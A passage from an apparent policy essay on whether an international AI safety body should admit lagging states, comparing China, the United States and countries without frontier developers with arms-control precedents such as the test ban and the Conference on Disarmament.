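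The best evidence that foreign ideas reached Chinese companies comes from voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers promised to set risk thresholds at which they would take protective measures. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed at the time, and two others signed later. An alliance of AI companies guided by China's industry ministry drew up a domestic version of the promises, which seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues count this as a success for China's safety experts, but without evidence that companies have tested their models differently or delayed a release, it shows only that they made the promises.

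China's leaders also began to talk more about AI risks. In July 2024 the Communist Party set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. In April 2025 its Politburo warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" at a study session and called for monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. The association can't have caused the first statement, which came seven months before its launch. Singer and colleagues suggest that its experts may have influenced the second. This is plausible because academics like them often advise China's leaders, but China's own research on AI risks could have had the same effect.

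Much of the experts' foreign contact came through summits, unofficial dialogues and joint scientific reports, none of which required China to belong to the institutes' network. This supports Acharya's observation that states can learn from a group before joining it. It also supports the decision to invite China to Bletchley Park, where Chinese officials saw Britain and the United States announce the kind of institute China later imitated.

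In July 2026 one of the association's members, the research academy under the industry ministry, launched an international initiative to pool methods for evaluating AI models. This resembles China's growing confidence in the ASEAN Regional Forum, where it went from resisting proposals to making them. To show that contact had changed China's conduct at home, the association or one of its members would need to be more like the Foreign Ministry's old disarmament division, with its own staff and a say in whether a dangerous model can be released.

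### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company that builds the most advanced AI models. The UN panel reported that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries. Many of those other countries have little AI regulation, and the officials who will write it may be new to the subject.

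These officials are the most likely to be persuaded. Like the Ukrainians whom Checkel studied, they have few earlier positions to defend, and no powerful domestic AI developer is likely to oppose them. An international body can also offer them help they want. In consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments ranked building capacity, such as training and infrastructure, as their first priority, while most other groups put safety first. A body that helped a ministry write its first testing law could have a lasting influence on the ministry.

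Persuading the governments of AI laggards would do little at first about the most dangerous models, because these governments have no frontier developers to regulate. It could matter more if a developer later moved to one of these countries or built data centers there. It would also matter whenever an international body voted on its rules.

The harder question, as with Myanmar in ASEAN, is whose norms AI laggards will learn. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training, according to its state media. Basu expects China to use its new organization to build support for state control of AI before votes at the UN. Basu also wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions, but dozens have since done so. Still, Basu may well be right that these governments take help from several powers without adopting any one power's ideology. If a safety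 club makes them wait years to join, other organizations will train their officials in the meantime.

These states are therefore the least risky to admit with a low bar for entry, provided they cannot immediately block strict rules. Existing members could give them technical help and seats in working groups before giving them a full vote.

### China as a capable rival

Whether China counts as a laggard depends on the standard. China requires safety assessments of generative AI and labels on certain AI-generated material, binding rules in areas where the United States relies heavily on voluntary arrangements. But China would fall short of a standard that required independent tests for catastrophic risks and let foreigners check the results.

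The people who represent China on AI safety are experienced, and some already believe much of what a safety body would try to teach them. Membership could give them influence in Beijing, which they need more than persuasion. If the body regularly asked for test results and technical papers, someone in China would have to produce them, and the safety experts could request staff and money for the work. The Conference on Disarmament strengthened China's diplomats in much the same way. This potential influence is a better reason to include China in technical work than the hope of changing its experts' minds.

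Foreign approval is a less reliable way to influence China than it was during the test ban talks, when many developing countries criticized China. China now presents itself as their champion in AI, and many of them belong to an organization that it founded and hosts. They could still embarrass China if one of its models caused serious harm abroad, but they may be reluctant to criticize a government that trains their officials and supplies them with cheap technology.

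China's government has considerable power over its AI companies, though it has lately favored growth over restraint. The association has much less power. Its exact relationship to the government was still unclear in 2025, and there is no evidence that it can influence the army or the security services. In the 1980s, by contrast, the army sent its own officers to Geneva. A body that admitted China would have good reason to ask for delegates who are not only university professors but also officials from the ministries that regulate AI and, eventually, members of the armed forces.

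### The United States as a leading state that rejects outside oversight

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain advanced models for up to thirty days before release. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or approval. Since the US government does not require its own approval for a release, it is unlikely to let foreign inspectors veto one.

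American officials are experienced in these discussions, and the ones most open to persuasion may have little power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the administration's new name for the US safety institute, has made testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. But the president's order gave the lead on early access to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, while the center's parent agency has only a consultative role. If the center's staff came home from an international meeting in favor of stricter rules, they would still have to convince those three.

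Disapproval isn't likely to work well either, because the United States can assemble a friendly audience, as it did in June when thirty-four countries signed its statement. Entry conditions have a similar weakness. Latvia changed its laws because it badly wanted to join European organizations, but an AI body has nothing obvious to offer a country that already has most of the world's computing power.

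The founders might still want to admit the United States, even with little expectation of socializing it, because rules that left it out would not cover the companies that own most of that computing power. The voting rule would then matter a great deal, because under consensus the United States could block any standard stricter than it wanted, whereas separate obligations would let other members go further.

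American companies may offer a better route. Those that already let the government test their models have less to lose from a general rule and might want their competitors to follow it too. Membership could give them a reason to organize, as it does for exporters in the argument about trade bodies. But companies might just as easily lobby together against any rule.

The American case also shows that a founding member can quickly become much less willing to regulate AI. The United States was the first chair of the institutes' network. In January 2025, about two months after the network first met, President Trump took office and within hours canceled the order that had set much of the previous government's AI policy. Entry conditions can't solve this problem, and neither can safeguards that apply only to newcomers, like those the EU has been discussing.

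### How AI differs from arms control

China signed the test ban sixteen years after it joined the Conference on Disarmament. AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. The UN panel reported that AI agents' capacity to do software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. If that rate continues, it will multiply by 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months between the first and second sessions of the Global Dialogue. Some of what delegates learn at one session will be out of date by the next.

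Fast change could also help persuasion, since a new and uncertain situation is one of Checkel's conditions for it. AI diplomacy has sometimes moved quickly. China launched its association only fifteen months after Britain and the United States announced their institutes, but it could do so because the experts and their organizations already existed and the association didn't require any company to give anything up.

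Another difference is that private companies build most advanced AI models, while states owned the nuclear weapons laboratories, so China's leaders could order theirs to stop testing. AI companies have their own interests and increasingly attend international meetings. In June 2026 France invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies. A UN agency has also created a commission of about forty-four members, including heads of state, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft.

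An international body can reach developers directly, even if their governments stay out. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments six months before the network met without China. But a company that accepts a safety norm still faces pressure from competitors and its own government. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, so an American company could lose government contracts by keeping a promise it made abroad.

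Companies can also spread AI models faster than anyone could export missiles. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, the numbers that let anyone run or modify them. People downloaded Qwen models more than three billion times in six months and made over 300,000 variants. China could still cancel a missile delivery when the United States objected to the sale, but nobody can recall a published model from every computer that holds a copy. If a laggard improves its rules after five years of membership, the models its companies released before then will still be in use.

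Experts disagree about how dangerous it is to publish powerful AI models, so the founders would have to settle that question before they could say which states were laggards. Bengio, a co-chair of the UN panel, has warned that publishing increasingly powerful models could be catastrophic. Fu Ying replied in 2025 that open models may be easier to misuse but that openness also helps people find problems.

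The findings of an AI safety body could be dangerous. Staff who test whether a model can help build a biological weapon or attack a power grid need to know how to draw out those abilities, and the results show where the model is strongest. By contrast, a delegate in Geneva could learn a great deal about arms control without seeing a bomb design. American policymakers worry that technical cooperation with China would improve capabilities with military uses. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's safety association, is on a US trade blacklist.

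Members would therefore have even more reason to keep a rival out of the small, private meetings where persuasion is most likely. One answer is to separate the subjects, so that a working group discusses how to report accidents or design a reliable test without exchanging the most dangerous results. Singapore has already cooperated in this way with the Beijing academy, on tests designed to find a model's weaknesses. But if the safest subjects are also the least important, the rival's officials may learn little that would change their policies.

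Finally, a state excluded from an AI body can join another or start its own. China's organization went from a proposal to twenty-nine signatures in a year. The network's decision to begin without China probably doesn't explain this, because China had published its own plan for global AI governance in October 2023, before the first safety institutes existed. Guterres described the new organization as a "natural development" of that plan. Admitting China to the network in 2024 might not have stopped China from starting its own organization.

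Rival bodies weaken entry conditions, because an applicant that dislikes one body's terms can get training, technology and recognition from another. They also weaken social influence, since a government criticized in one group may find praise in another. Eastern European governments had no comparable alternative to the EU in the 1990s.

For now, the groups overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, in June 2026 and signed China's agreement the following month. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 and China's agreement on July 31, 2026 (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Officials from these countries can compare what each group requires and carry useful practices from one to the other. If Washington made its partners choose, some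 governments might leave China's organization, but others might leave the American one. A safety body would then lose contact with the officials it had the best chance of persuading.
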